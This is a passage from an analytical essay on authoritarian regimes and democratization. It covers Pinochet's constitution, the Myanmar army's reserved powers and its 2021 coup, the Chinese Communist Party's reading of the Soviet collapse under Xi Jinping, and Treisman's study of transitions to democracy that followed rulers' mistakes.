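Pinochet did not choose to liberalize in 1988. He had hoped to rule until 1997, and he tried to cancel the vote when he lost. Rinke and Kressel (2022) go further in *How Augusto Pinochet's Constitution Came into Existence*, arguing that the constitution was meant to sustain a de facto dictatorship indefinitely. Barros disagrees because much of the text limits future civilian politicians, which would have been pointless if the generals never expected to hand over power. These readings can both be right, since the permanent articles planned a restricted democracy while the temporary ones kept delaying it.

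The other commanders come closer to having made a choice. In 1980 they accepted a procedure that could remove Pinochet, though they probably did not expect it to, and in 1988 they enforced it. Barros concludes from this that a dictatorship can bind itself with rules if several people share power and none of them can change the rules alone. Leigh's dismissal suggests that sharing power gave limited protection, but Pinochet could not govern without an air force commander, and Leigh's replacement refused him in 1988.

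Sharing power alone may not have been enough. A narrow defeat would have been easier to falsify, and the commanders would have found it harder to know who had won. They could also be strict with Pinochet because he, not the armed forces, had lost the plebiscite. Whether he made a mistake in Treisman's sense depends on his odds in 1980, when he had good reason to believe he would also control the count.

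## Myanmar: an opening designed by the army and reversed by it

Myanmar's generals, like Chile's, wrote a constitution to protect themselves before they let voters choose a government. Chile's officers then lost their reserved powers one at a time, but Myanmar's army still had all of its powers when it overthrew the elected government in February 2021, ten years after the opening began.

### The roadmap

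The army had ruled Myanmar, then called Burma, since 1962. In 1988 a nationwide uprising brought down a socialist government of former officers. Soldiers crushed the protests, and a new junta took over. It held an election in 1990, and the National League for Democracy (NLD) won about four fifths of the seats, although its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, was under house arrest. The junta refused to hand over power and claimed that voters had only chosen representatives to help draft a constitution.

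A National Convention began drafting a constitution in 1993 but broke off in 1996, after the NLD had walked out. In August 2003 the prime minister, General Khin Nyunt, announced a seven-step "roadmap" to democracy, without dates. The convention would reconvene and finish the constitution, and a referendum, an election and a new parliament would follow. The junta purged Khin Nyunt the next year but kept his plan. According to *Explaining Myanmar's regime transition* (Jones, 2014), the constitution that the delegates approved in 2007 was almost identical to the one proposed in 1996.

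The junta held the referendum in May 2008, days after Cyclone Nargis had devastated the Irrawaddy delta, and claimed that more than 90 per cent of voters had said yes.

### The army's powers in the 2008 constitution

The 2008 constitution, available in English as Constitute Project's *Myanmar 2008 (rev. 2015) Subsequently amended*, lists a leading political role for the armed forces among the country's basic aims. The commander-in-chief names a quarter of the members of parliament, 110 of 440 in the lower house and 56 of 224 in the upper. An amendment needs the votes of more than 75 per cent of all members. The 498 elected members make up exactly 75 per cent, so they cannot pass one without the vote of at least one officer. Changes to the most important clauses, including the rule on amendments, also need the approval of more than half of all eligible voters.

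The commander also chooses the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, who can remain serving officers. Choosing the home affairs minister gives him control of the police as well as the army. Parliament can reject his choices only by proving that they lack the legal qualifications. The army's members of parliament pick one of the three candidates for president, and the two who lose become vice-presidents. Nobody with a foreign spouse or child can be president, a rule that Jones says the junta designed to exclude Suu Kyi, whose sons are British.

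The constitution also bars legal action against members of the junta for anything they did in the course of their duties. If an attempt to seize power by force threatens the country's unity or sovereignty, the president can declare an emergency and transfer all executive, legislative and judicial power to the commander. The president must first consult the National Defence and Security Council, where the army controls six of the eleven seats.

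### Why the junta handed over

The NLD boycotted the November 2010 election, and the army's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) won easily. The junta's leader, Than Shwe, who was in his late seventies, did not take the presidency. It went to Thein Sein, a retired general who had been his prime minister, and Min Aung Hlaing took command of the army.

Jones rejects most of the usual explanations for the handover. Exports grew from $167 million in 1988 to $8.7 billion in 2010 despite sanctions, and China's influence had not suddenly become intolerable. The junta had little reason to fear a revolt. It had quickly crushed the protests that Buddhist monks led in 2007, and only 8 per cent of people surveyed in 2010 and 2011 said they were ready to join a political protest. Nor was the army openly split. Jones's best argument is that the generals had been trying to install a constitution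 of this kind since the early 1990s, so pressures that arose in the late 2000s cannot explain why they wanted one.

Jones argues instead that armies tend to withdraw once they have contained the danger that brought them in. Myanmar's officers feared above all that the country would break up, because ethnic minorities along its borders had been fighting the government for decades. After 1988 China and Thailand stopped supporting the rebels and began to trade with the junta. The army doubled in size, and most rebel groups signed ceasefires. Their leaders received development money and shares in logging and mining ventures, and the government then moved the sale of gems and timber to Yangon, where it could control the income. By 2004 almost every group had stopped fighting. David Abel, a general who had served in the government, told Jones that this was why the junta could go ahead with the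 roadmap.

This explains when the army felt safe enough to hand over, but not why Than Shwe retired. Callahan (2012), in *The Generals Loosen Their Grip*, says that nobody knows. She reports the common view that he chose successors in the government and the army who could not threaten him, his family or their businesses. He had good reason to worry about retirement, because in 2002 his own junta had put Ne Win, the country's dictator until 1988, under house arrest, where he died. The immunity clause protected Than Shwe in law, and dividing his powers between two men meant that neither could easily move against him.

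### Why Thein Sein went further

Than Shwe's arrangements also left him unable to control what came next. Thein Sein took office on 30 March 2011 and began reforms that, in Callahan's view, nobody had planned before that month. His most important ally was Shwe Mann, another retired general, who was speaker of the lower house. Perhaps four to six of the ministers and advisers with any influence in the army fully supported Thein Sein.

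Thein Sein said he had changed his mind when he saw the delta after the cyclone. Callahan adds several less noble motives. As prime minister, Thein Sein had seen other governments shun Myanmar, and he knew how far it had fallen behind its neighbours. The country was due to chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2014 and to join a regional single market in 2015. The reformers may also have hoped that distancing themselves from the junta would reduce their risk of prosecution.

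*The Democrats' Opportunity* (Min Zin and Joseph, 2012) also mentions the generals' reliance on China and their need to deal with the West. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Myanmar Changed and What It Means* notes that many senior generals had fought Chinese-backed Communists as young officers. Since the early 2000s, military analysts had reportedly warned in classified documents that reliance on China endangered the country's independence.

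Jones's argument about timing does not rule out these motives, because it concerns the handover, which the junta had prepared for years. Thein Sein's reforms began only in 2011, and some were consistent with worry about China. He suspended work on the Myitsone dam, a large Chinese-backed project, and improved relations with the United States. Sanctions gave the new president something to gain from releasing prisoners, though they had not forced the army from power.

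The constitution limited what the army could lose from these reforms. Callahan thought the officers found the new arrangement tolerable because they had immunity, a veto over major changes and old comrades in the government. Unlike the Kuomintang in Taiwan, the officers had no good reason to expect to win a free election, and the 1990 result suggested they would lose badly.

### From the by-elections to the state counsellor

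Thein Sein met Suu Kyi in August 2011. Over the next year or so his government released most political prisoners, legalized trade unions and protests, and lifted many restrictions on the press and the internet. The NLD agreed to run in the April 2012 by-elections and won 43 of the 45 seats, including one for Suu Kyi. Western governments then dropped most of their sanctions.

The president could not give the army orders. He wrote twice to Min Aung Hlaing to ask that troops in the northern state of Kachin stop fighting unless rebels attacked them, but the fighting went on. Callahan argued in 2012 that Myanmar was no longer a military dictatorship, because people could discuss and influence matters that the junta had treated as national security. Min Zin and Joseph maintained that it still was one, because serving or retired generals ran every important institution. Callahan described daily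 politics well, but Min Zin and Joseph's view better explains the 2021 coup.

In June 2015 the army's members of parliament blocked a proposal to lower the threshold for constitutional amendments from 75 to 70 per cent. In November the NLD won 390 seats and the USDP won 41. This gave the NLD a majority even counting the army's seats, and the army let it take office.

Suu Kyi still could not be president, so her party elected Htin Kyaw, a close associate. In April 2016 it created the post of state counsellor for her by an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority. The officers objected that this was unconstitutional and refused to vote. Suu Kyi had already said she would be "above the president", and in practice she was. In January 2017 a gunman at Yangon airport murdered Ko Ni, the lawyer widely credited with the idea for the post. Police accused a former lieutenant colonel of planning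 the murder but never caught him.

### The road to the coup

In 2012 Callahan warned that an NLD government might either give in to the generals too much or confront them so strongly that they would push it aside. Suu Kyi tried both approaches. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, and two years later she went to the International Court of Justice to defend Myanmar against a charge of genocide.

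She also tried to reduce the army's powers by legal means. In March 2020 parliament voted on a long list of constitutional amendments, including an NLD proposal to cut the army's share of seats in stages. The party's proposal to delete a clause about a parliamentary defence committee made up of officers won 412 votes, according to *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020). That was well short of the three quarters required, so the clause stayed. The NLD had no prospect of changing any of the provisions that mattered to the army.

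The NLD won by an even larger margin in November 2020, and the USDP fell to 33 seats. The army alleged millions of irregularities in the voter lists, but the election commission rejected the claim.

Min Aung Hlaing was due to retire as commander when he turned 65 in July 2021. People had speculated since at least 2012 that he wanted to be president. Because the army's own members of parliament would support him, he needed the votes of only 167 of the 498 elected members, about a third, but the USDP won far fewer seats than that. Once he retired, his successor would control the army's seats and ministries.

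No document shows that this was why he acted, and some officers may have feared that a second NLD government would find more ways around the constitution. But the army had accepted a similar election defeat in 2015, and its legal powers were just as safe in 2021. His approaching retirement was one of the few changes since then, and he did later take the presidency.

On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and the president, Win Myint. Myint Swe, the vice-president nominated by the army, became acting president, declared an emergency and transferred power to Min Aung Hlaing. In 2012, Callahan had listed him among the officials who seemed out of step with Thein Sein's reforms.

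The army's claim to be following the constitution was weak. A vice-president can take over only if the presidency is vacant, and Win Myint later testified that he had refused to resign when officers told him to. The emergency clause also requires an attempt to seize power by "insurgency, violence and wrongful forcible means", and errors in voter lists hardly fit that description.

### Civil war and another army-run election

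The historian Thant Myint-U (2021), in *Myanmar's Coming Revolution*, wrote that the army had meant to "surgically shift power within the existing constitutional framework". The generals apparently expected to remove the NLD, hold another election and keep the system they had designed. But after ten years of relative freedom, people went on strike and filled the streets. In four months the security forces killed more than 800 people and arrested nearly 5,000. Some elected members of parliament declared the constitution void and formed a rival National Unity Government. In another essay, *What next for Burma?*, Thant Myint-U wrote that the fight was no longer over elections and constitutional amendments.

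Many protesters took up arms, some with training from the ethnic rebel groups, and several of those groups returned to war. In October 2023 an alliance of three of them began an offensive that captured much of northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. The army later recovered some territory, partly because China pressured the rebels. By April 2026 a monitoring group had counted nearly 8,000 civilians killed since the coup and 22,208 political prisoners still in jail, according to AP's *Myanmar military chief who led 2021 army takeover takes presidency* (2026). The war's total death toll is probably much higher.

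The constitution normally allows a one-year emergency with two six-month extensions. The junta kept its emergency going for four and a half years, until July 2025. It had dissolved the NLD in 2023 for refusing to register under new rules, and it held elections without the party in three rounds between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. The Asian Network for Free Elections found that voting took place in only 42 per cent of the country's territory. The USDP won 339 of the 421 seats at stake.

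On 3 April 2026 the new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge*, 2026). He took office a week later. All but two of his 30 ministers were officers, former officers, USDP politicians or members of the previous junta's government. Suu Kyi, then 80, was serving a 27-year sentence.

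The constitution bars the president from also commanding the army, so he passed the command to a close aide, General Ye Win Oo. Than Shwe also divided the two offices in 2011, and he soon lost control of policy.

In July the president presented his own five-year road map and criticized ASEAN's peace plan (ABC News, *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticizes ASEAN peace plan*, 2026). The election has brought him limited recognition abroad. In November ASEAN still barred him from its summit (Myanmar Now, *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing remains barred from ASEAN summit despite assuming presidency*, 2026), though he was due to attend other regional meetings in Vietnam later that month.

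### What the reserved powers did

The army would probably not have allowed the opening without its reserved powers. Because of them, it could lose the 2015 election and still keep everything it considered essential, and Myanmar had a freer decade as a result. But those powers also kept the army and the police outside civilian control, so in 2021 no elected politician could dismiss the commander or call on another force to stop him.

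The army could have staged a coup without any of these clauses, as it did in 1962. They made a coup easier by preventing civilians from weakening the army beforehand. Chile's Congress could repeal such powers once the right-wing parties agreed, but in Myanmar the officers had to consent. The NLD could get around a single clause, as it did by creating the post of state counsellor, but each success gave the army another grievance without reducing its forces.

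The veto and control of the three ministries also protected the army better than they protected its commander, Min Aung Hlaing. These powers would have passed intact to his successor, while he would have depended in retirement largely on the next commander's goodwill.

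## China: the lessons the Communist Party drew from the Soviet collapse

China's leaders considered political liberalization in the 1980s but abandoned the idea in 1989. After the Soviet Union broke up two years later, the Chinese Communist Party had its officials and scholars study why. Under Xi Jinping, who became general secretary in 2012, the Party has blamed Gorbachev for the collapse and ruled out reforms like his.

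### The reform of 1987

Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao Zedong's death, complained in a 1980 speech that Party committees and individual leaders held too much power. The speech became the basis for a 1987 plan of political reform, according to Country Studies' *The Third Wave of Reform, Beginning in 1986*. By then the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, had lost his job because of student protests, and conservatives had begun a campaign against "bourgeois liberalization", their name for Western political ideas. Zhao Ziyang, who replaced Hu, kept the campaign inside the Party and away from economic policy. Zhao's closest aide, Bao Tong (2005), recalls in *Remembering Zhao Ziyang* that Zhao asked the campaigners who would take responsibility if the economy went wrong. Nobody volunteered, and the campaign "died a painless death".

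Bao directed the Party's research office on political reform and led the team that drafted the documents for the Party congress of October 1987. Zhao told the delegates that reform was "irreversible", according to Beijing Review (2011). His report proposed separating the Party from the government, so that Party officials would stop interfering in the government's daily work. Yan, who had apparently helped to draft the report, explained the idea to the public in the *People's Daily*. Gorbachev took a similar step a year later when he closed the departments through which his Central Committee supervised industry.

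Zhao's plan was a controlled opening, since it included no elections the Party could lose. *Dashed hopes and bad omens*, a review of two books on the period, reports that Bao suggested the separation of powers "could not simply be rejected", and that Zhao resisted this. But Zhao kept Bao as his right-hand man.

One of the two books, Julian Gewirtz's *Never Turn Back*, shows that the leadership also considered an independent judiciary and wrote these discussions out of the official history after 1989, according to the Harvard Academy. The other, by the historian Frank Dikötter, is much more sceptical of the Party's intentions. Zhao did conclude, in memoirs he secretly recorded years after his fall, that China should become a parliamentary democracy. The memoirs are poor evidence of what he wanted in 1987, because he may have changed his mind under house arrest.

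Zhao might have fallen anyway. A contributor to the online magazine ChinaFile argues that Zhao never had a firm grip on power, that Deng's support for his reforms wavered, and that conservatives were already trying to bring him down when the economy overheated in 1988.

In the spring of 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and were still there when Gorbachev visited in May. Zhao opposed martial law and lost. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way into the city and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Bao served seven years in prison, and the Party expelled him in 1992, according to the 8964 Museum. The congress report of 1987 is still available to Chinese readers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bao Tong, senior Chinese official turned pro-democracy activist, dies at 90*.

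### Two explanations for the Soviet collapse

Chinese leaders thought similar mistakes had caused both the Tiananmen protests and the fall of the Soviet Union. Their first conclusion, according to The American Interest's *How China Is Ruled* (2008), was that a party with a divided leadership cannot survive a crisis. Splits among Soviet Communists had let the opposition in, and quarrels among Chinese Party leaders in the 1980s had kept the Party from suppressing liberal ideas. *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist Party* lists four threats the Party identified: economic stagnation, social discontent, subversive ideas and political pluralism.

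The Party studied the Soviet collapse between 1993 and 2004. The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022) identifies Zeng Qinghong as the study's sponsor. Zeng was a close ally of Jiang Zemin, who led the Party for most of that time. The fullest account by a Chinese participant is *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union* by Zuo Fengrong, a specialist in Soviet history at the school where the Party trains its senior officials. Zuo writes that Jiang called in 1996 for research into the deeper causes. More than 40 historians met in Shanghai the next year, and in 2001 a department of the Central Committee invited American specialists to a seminar.

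The American political scientist David Shambaugh drew on these studies for *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008), which lists 44 lessons the Chinese took from the collapse. He found that Chinese researchers traced the collapse to decay in the Soviet party since Stalin's time, whereas Westerners tended to blame Gorbachev. In the Chinese view, the party's ideology had become dogma, its organization was dormant, its officials were entrenched and the Soviet economy was stagnant. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, the Chinese researchers thought Gorbachev was right to see the need for reform, but wrong to attempt political and economic reform at the same time.

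This explanation implied that the Party should keep adapting. China was already far ahead of the Soviet bloc in economic reform, so its leaders concentrated on making the Party more professional. Deng's rules on retirement and fixed terms fitted this approach because they kept leaders from growing old in office as Brezhnev had.

Zuo divides the Chinese scholars into two groups. She belongs to the first, historians of the Soviet Union who work mainly from Russian sources. They look for the causes of the collapse in the system Stalin built. One of them, Gao Fang, wrote that the Soviet party died less from Gorbachev's actions than from "the poison brewed by Stalin", by which he meant personal rule and a privileged bureaucracy. These historians also blame an arms race that left too little for consumers, and the failure to give the republics the rights the constitution promised. They conclude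 that a socialist country has to reform.

Scholars of Marxist theory argue that Soviet leaders abandoned their doctrine, starting with Nikita Khrushchev, who denounced Stalin in 1956, and ending with Gorbachev. In their account, openness and ideological pluralism destroyed people's faith in socialism, and hostile foreign powers took advantage. They conclude that China's Communist Party must strengthen its ideological work and eliminate corruption.

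Both explanations had supporters among the Party's leaders. The Party presented the results of its long study at a Central Committee meeting in September 2004. As the meeting ended, Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, took command of the armed forces and gave a speech calling Gorbachev a traitor to socialism. The Party sent the speech to all its members, and Gao (2013) writes in *Beijing Observation* that many could not believe Hu had said it.

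### Xi's account

The theorists were gaining influence before Xi took office. Zuo dates this shift to about 2011, the twentieth anniversary of the collapse, when the historians were doing their best archival work but the theorists were reaching more people.

In December 2012, a month after he became general secretary, Xi told officials in the southern province of Guangdong why he thought the Soviet Union had fallen. He blamed wavering beliefs first. By repudiating Lenin, Stalin and its own history, he said, the Soviet party had confused people's thinking and undermined its organizations at every level. He also said that the army had been taken away from the Party, so the men who tried to save the country in August 1991 "didn't have the instruments to exert power". Then, he said, Gorbachev disbanded the Party with a casual statement, and "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist".

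The state media did not publish these remarks. Gao Yu, a Beijing journalist whom the authorities had twice imprisoned over the 1989 movement, made them public in January 2013 from a summary then circulating among officials. The English wording varies, and a press report in MCLC's *vows of change belie private warning* has "nobody was a real man". But there is little doubt that Xi said something very like this, because he repeated the point to senior officials in 2018. Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* translates the later speech, in which Xi said that the Soviet party had taken power with 200,000 members, defeated Hitler with 2 million and lost power with nearly 20 million. He gave the same reason as before, that its members' ideals and faith had disappeared.

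Xi denied that Chinese reform had lagged behind in any area and said there were things the Party would not change "no matter in how long a time passes". He did not reject reform itself, but he objected to people who counted only a move towards Western political institutions as real reform.

In April 2013 the Party's General Office sent officials a confidential notice on "the ideological sphere", known as Document No. 9. It listed seven trends as dangerous: constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics, independent journalism, "historical nihilism", and doubts about whether China's reforms were socialist. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013), a translation of the text, notes that a harsh crackdown on lawyers, journalists and academics followed. ChinaFile's editors could not tell at the time whether the document represented the whole leadership or one faction,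 but their *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) describes it as setting the tone of Xi's rule. The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* recounts that police arrested Gao Yu for leaking the document and that she confessed on state television.

"Historical nihilism" means, in practice, any account of the past that discredits the Party or its heroes. Elizabeth Perry, a historian of China at Harvard, traces the idea to a speech that Jiang gave in December 1989 about Tiananmen and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, a set of expert commentaries by Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues, she suggests that Xi learned it from the Party's chief ideologist, Wang Huning, who had borrowed it from Allan Bloom, an American critic of universities. This is only an informed guess. The Party certainly acted on the idea, and in 2018 China passed a law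 against defaming revolutionary heroes and martyrs.

The Party's training films show how the emphasis changed. Sine compares two made under Li Shenming, a leading Marxist theorist. The 2006 film has a long discussion of how Soviet officials became a corrupt, privileged class. The film that officials across China had to watch in early 2022 never mentions corruption, defends Stalin at length, and accuses Gorbachev of betraying communism. But Sine finds that both films mainly blame Western ideas and Soviet leaders who turned against their own doctrine. He therefore thinks the leadership changed its message to officials more than its own view of why the Soviet Union collapsed.

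Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who contributed to the same commentaries as Perry, points out that Chinese scholars no longer do much research on the Soviet economy, military spending and ethnic conflict, or on why communist parties survived in Vietnam and Cuba. He thinks the current explanation reflects the Party's political priorities, not new research.

Xi has kept part of the historians' explanation. In January 2021 he said that a major reason the Soviet Union collapsed was that its Communist Party had become a privileged group that protected only itself. His campaign against corruption follows from that diagnosis, and both groups of scholars could support it.

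### Did Gorbachev's reforms cause the collapse?

Part of Xi's account is right. The Soviet Union was in no immediate danger in 1985, and a leader who had left the Party's hierarchy alone would probably have kept the country together for longer.

Xi's explanation of the collapse is less convincing. Gorbachev turned to political reform largely because officials were ignoring his economic decrees, not because Western ideas had shaken his faith. The Chinese scholar Han Kedi, whose work Zuo discusses, found that American policy towards the Soviet Union had changed little for decades, which makes it a poor explanation for a sudden collapse.

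Xi is also wrong about the army. The plotters of August 1991 had the defence minister on their side, but their troops would not storm Yeltsin's headquarters. A stricter chain of command might have helped them, but rules about who commands an army can't guarantee that soldiers will fire on a crowd.

Xi and Zuo disagree about why nobody defended the Soviet Party. Xi says its members had stopped believing in it. Zuo argues that blaming a few traitors cannot explain why millions of members did nothing, and that the Party had lost people's support because it served its own officials. The Soviet record supports her, since many officials were by then making money from the reforms and had little reason to defend the old system. Belief had weakened too, but more indoctrination would hardly have offset officials' financial interest in the reforms.

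China's Communist Party reformed the economy without holding elections like Gorbachev's, but its success is weak evidence that the same policy would have worked in the Soviet Union. In 1979 most Chinese were peasants, who produced more as soon as the state let them farm their own plots. The Soviet Union had to change how its ministries and giant factories worked, and their managers could resist.

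The Soviet Union is also only one case. Taiwan's Kuomintang was built on the Soviet model too, and it shared China's language and much of its history. It opened up in the same years as the Soviet party and won elections for most of the following decade. It had advantages that the Soviet party lacked, above all a record of rapid growth, but from the 1990s the Chinese Communist Party had such a record as well. Taiwan is an awkward model for Beijing, which claims the island and rejects the legitimacy of its government.

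Other rulers have also learned from their neighbours' failures, and the lesson has depended partly on what they already wanted. De Klerk, who faced a revolt that he could contain but not end, concluded from Rhodesia that Ian Smith had waited too long. Xi took over a rich government with no organized opposition, and he concluded from the Soviet collapse that Gorbachev should never have started reforming.

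Slater and Wong think the Chinese Communist Party missed its best moment to concede. They consider it too weak to have risked free elections in 1989, so the moment would have come later, after years of fast growth but before Xi closed off the discussion. Their theory also suggests why the Party missed it. The Kuomintang could see its share of the vote fall, but the Chinese Party holds no competitive national elections, so it never got the clearest warning. The claim that the Party missed an opportunity is hard to test, though, because it never tried to take one. It feared what a free press would reveal about Mao and 1989, and may never have had much confidence in its chances in free elections.

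Refusing to open up has not been disastrous for the Party either. In 2015 Shambaugh, who had praised the Party's adaptability in his book, argued that it was now ossifying. *China's Uncertain Future* (2015), in The American Interest, argued that his change of mind should worry Beijing. According to Dunleavy (2015), in *China Expert*, Shambaugh told an audience that spring that when he wrote the book, China had about half of the 25 weaknesses the Chinese had found in the late Soviet Union. More than ten years later, the Party is still in full control, with surveillance tools the KGB never had. Shambaugh could reply that the Soviet party also looked secure in 1985.

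### An unsettled succession

Mao's chosen successors rarely fared well. Liu Shaoqi died in prison and Lin Biao in a plane crash, and Deng sidelined the last of them. Deng wanted orderly successions, so he set term limits and encouraged leaders to make decisions together. Prospect notes that Xi "has done away with both". In 2018 China removed the president's limit of two five-year terms from its constitution. The more important post of general secretary had never had a formal limit, but Jiang and Hu had both handed it over.

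Deccan Herald's *China Leadership* reports that Xi has told officials the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake in choosing Gorbachev. Staying in office lets Xi put off the risk of making the same mistake with his own successor, though he has not given this as his reason for staying.

A meeting of the Central Committee in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026 set the next Party congress for the second half of 2027, according to the official news agency Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Xi will be 74 by then, and most analysts expect him to take a fourth term. The meeting did not call him the "People's Leader", a title that some had expected and that would have raised his status further.

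Xi has no obvious successor. Ding Xuexiang, a 64-year-old deputy premier, is one name to watch, but the China specialist Xulio Ríos told EFE in *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) that there are no conclusive signs that Xi is preparing him for the job. In *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for*, the Chinese writer Deng Yuwen points instead to several officials born in the 1970s who recently became governors, and to Zhu Junmin, born in 1972, who became acting mayor of Shanghai in September. Deng doubts that a recognized successor will emerge before the congress, if one emerges even then.

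Purges have made the choice harder. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. In August Xi's government removed the country's highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, after a corruption investigation. Attendance at the October meeting was the lowest since Mao's death in 1976, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026). The Party presents all this as a sign of health. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, think Xi has damaged trust among the people he would need by also purging his own allies.

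Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute describe Xi's dilemma over succession. If he names an heir, he gives power to a subordinate whose decisions he cannot fully control or predict. If he waits, no successor will have time to learn the job or build a following. Concentrating power has not made officials obey him reliably. In a speech published in October, Xi complained, as Gorbachev had in 1985, that officials carried out some instructions wrongly or not at all, and that some professed loyalty while doing as they pleased.

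China had two fairly orderly changes of leader, in 2002 and 2012, without holding a free election or legalizing a rival party. The succession became uncertain when Xi removed limits that Deng had imposed to protect the Party, so the refusal to democratize does not by itself explain the uncertainty.

If Xi dies or falls ill before he has settled the succession, a small group of senior officials will have to choose a new leader quickly, and many of the possible candidates will be in prison or in disgrace. The Soviet Politburo was also short of candidates when it chose Gorbachev.

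## Miscalculation: how often rulers opened up by mistake

Xi Jinping thinks Gorbachev blundered, and on that point Treisman agrees. Treisman's 2020 study attributes most transitions to democracy since 1800 to rulers' errors. It tests this explanation against five theories in which rulers share or give up power because they have good reason to.

### Five reasons to give up power

The best known of the five comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), in which a rich elite governs a poor majority that wants some of its wealth. The poor can rarely act together, but an economic crisis occasionally brings them onto the streets, and for a short time they could overthrow the elite. The elite can use force, which may be too damaging, or promise to share its income. The poor have little reason to believe the promise, because the elite can stop paying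 once the protesters go home.

Elections solve this problem because, as Acemoglu and Robinson stress, political institutions determine who will hold power in future as well as who benefits today. If the poor can vote, they can keep taxing the rich after the unrest ends. So the elite democratizes when repression costs too much and nobody believes its promises to redistribute. In one variant of the argument, the elite enfranchises only the middle class, if the threat comes from there.

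Treisman argues that if this theory is right, the historical record should show protesters making economic demands and rulers responding with political rights. Money should then flow to the protesters, who should calm down, and the rich should not take everything back soon afterwards.

The other four theories are simpler. Rulers may extend the vote so that citizens will fight in a war. Reformers may want politicians to compete by providing public goods, such as clean water, instead of buying support with jobs and favours, which gets expensive when there are many voters. A party may enfranchise people it expects to vote for it. Groups that have fought for years without a winner may accept elections as what Rustow called a "great compromise", perhaps through a pact.

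### What counts as a mistake

Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake only if he had a better option. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler with one option that has a 20 per cent chance of saving his regime and another that has a 10 per cent chance. Both are poor, but choosing the second is a mistake. It is a mistake of information if the ruler reasoned correctly from false beliefs, and a mistake of calculation if he had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. A ruler who gives up power because he cares more about avoiding bloodshed has made neither kind of mistake.

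Treisman classifies an episode as democratization by mistake if it involved an important mistake anywhere in the chain of events. This includes cases where a dictator starts a needless war, loses it and then skilfully negotiates his own exit. Treisman compares such a dictator to a chess player who is right to resign but should never have reached that position.

Greece in 1974 is the worked example in Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020). None of the five theories fits it. The junta's leader, Dimitrios Ioannidis, did not intend to democratize, and the generals who removed him wanted to avoid a war, so they had no need to win over soldiers with votes. Ioannidis had backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion, and his order to attack the Turks made his fellow officers mutiny. He later told an American diplomat that his hasty decision "might have been stupid".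 Treisman rates both errors as "very probably" contributing to his fall, and the bloodshed at the Athens Polytechnic the year before as only "maybe" contributing.

### What the study found

Treisman began with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that standard datasets record as democratization under at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a large rise on a democracy score within three years, others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding its first competitive elections, and the rest require both. He then dropped 46 episodes in which he found no democratic reform. These included Cuba in 1909, which was listed because American troops left, and Chile in the same year, listed because enough men had learned to read and could pass the literacy test for voting.

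For each of the remaining 270, he summarized the events, drawing on more than 2,000 sources in all, and rated his confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale. His figures count only the judgements he rated "probably" or "very probably" true. On average across the eight definitions, 74 per cent of democratizations followed at least one mistake. In 23 per cent the rulers chose reform deliberately, and in 3 per cent they were overthrown without having made a clear mistake. The share that followed a mistake ranges from 67 to 85 per cent depending on the definition. It rises from 59 per cent in the wave of democratization that ended in 1926 to 79 per cent after 1963.

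At least one of the five theories fits 29 per cent of the cases, including some where a mistake came first. The "great compromise" theory fits 16 per cent. The redistribution, war and party advantage theories fit about 5 per cent each, and the patronage theory fits 2 per cent.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits the evidence poorly, even though historians mention popular unrest before at least three quarters of democratizations. Treisman writes in Asterisk that in almost half of these cases, protesters overthrew the ruler and his successors democratized. In more than a fifth, the protests were about something other than redistribution, such as a lost war or a stolen election. Some rulers wanted the opposite of what the theory predicts. Poland's Communists, for example, hoped that sharing power with the opposition would help them push through painful price rises.

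South Africa is the only case that "very probably" fits, and South Korea in 1987 is one of the few that "probably" do.

Other researchers find more support for the theory, depending on how much of it they test. According to Treisman, David Art found clear evidence that fear of revolution had prompted reform in only two of 16 Western cases. But Haggard and Kaufman found conflict over distribution in about half of 78 more recent transitions, and Przeworski found that countries extended the vote more often after unrest. Fear of unrest seems to have led many rulers to reform, but few made the exact bargain that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

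The mistakes themselves are of ten kinds. Their shares add up to more than 74 per cent because many rulers made several.

| Mistake | Average share of democratizations (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26 |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22 |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22 |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18 |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as a lost war | 17 |
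| Splitting the regime's civilian supporters | 15 |
| Refusing concessions that might have calmed or divided opponents | 13 |
| Failing to repress or watch opponents | 12 |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10 |
| Choosing a covert reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8 |

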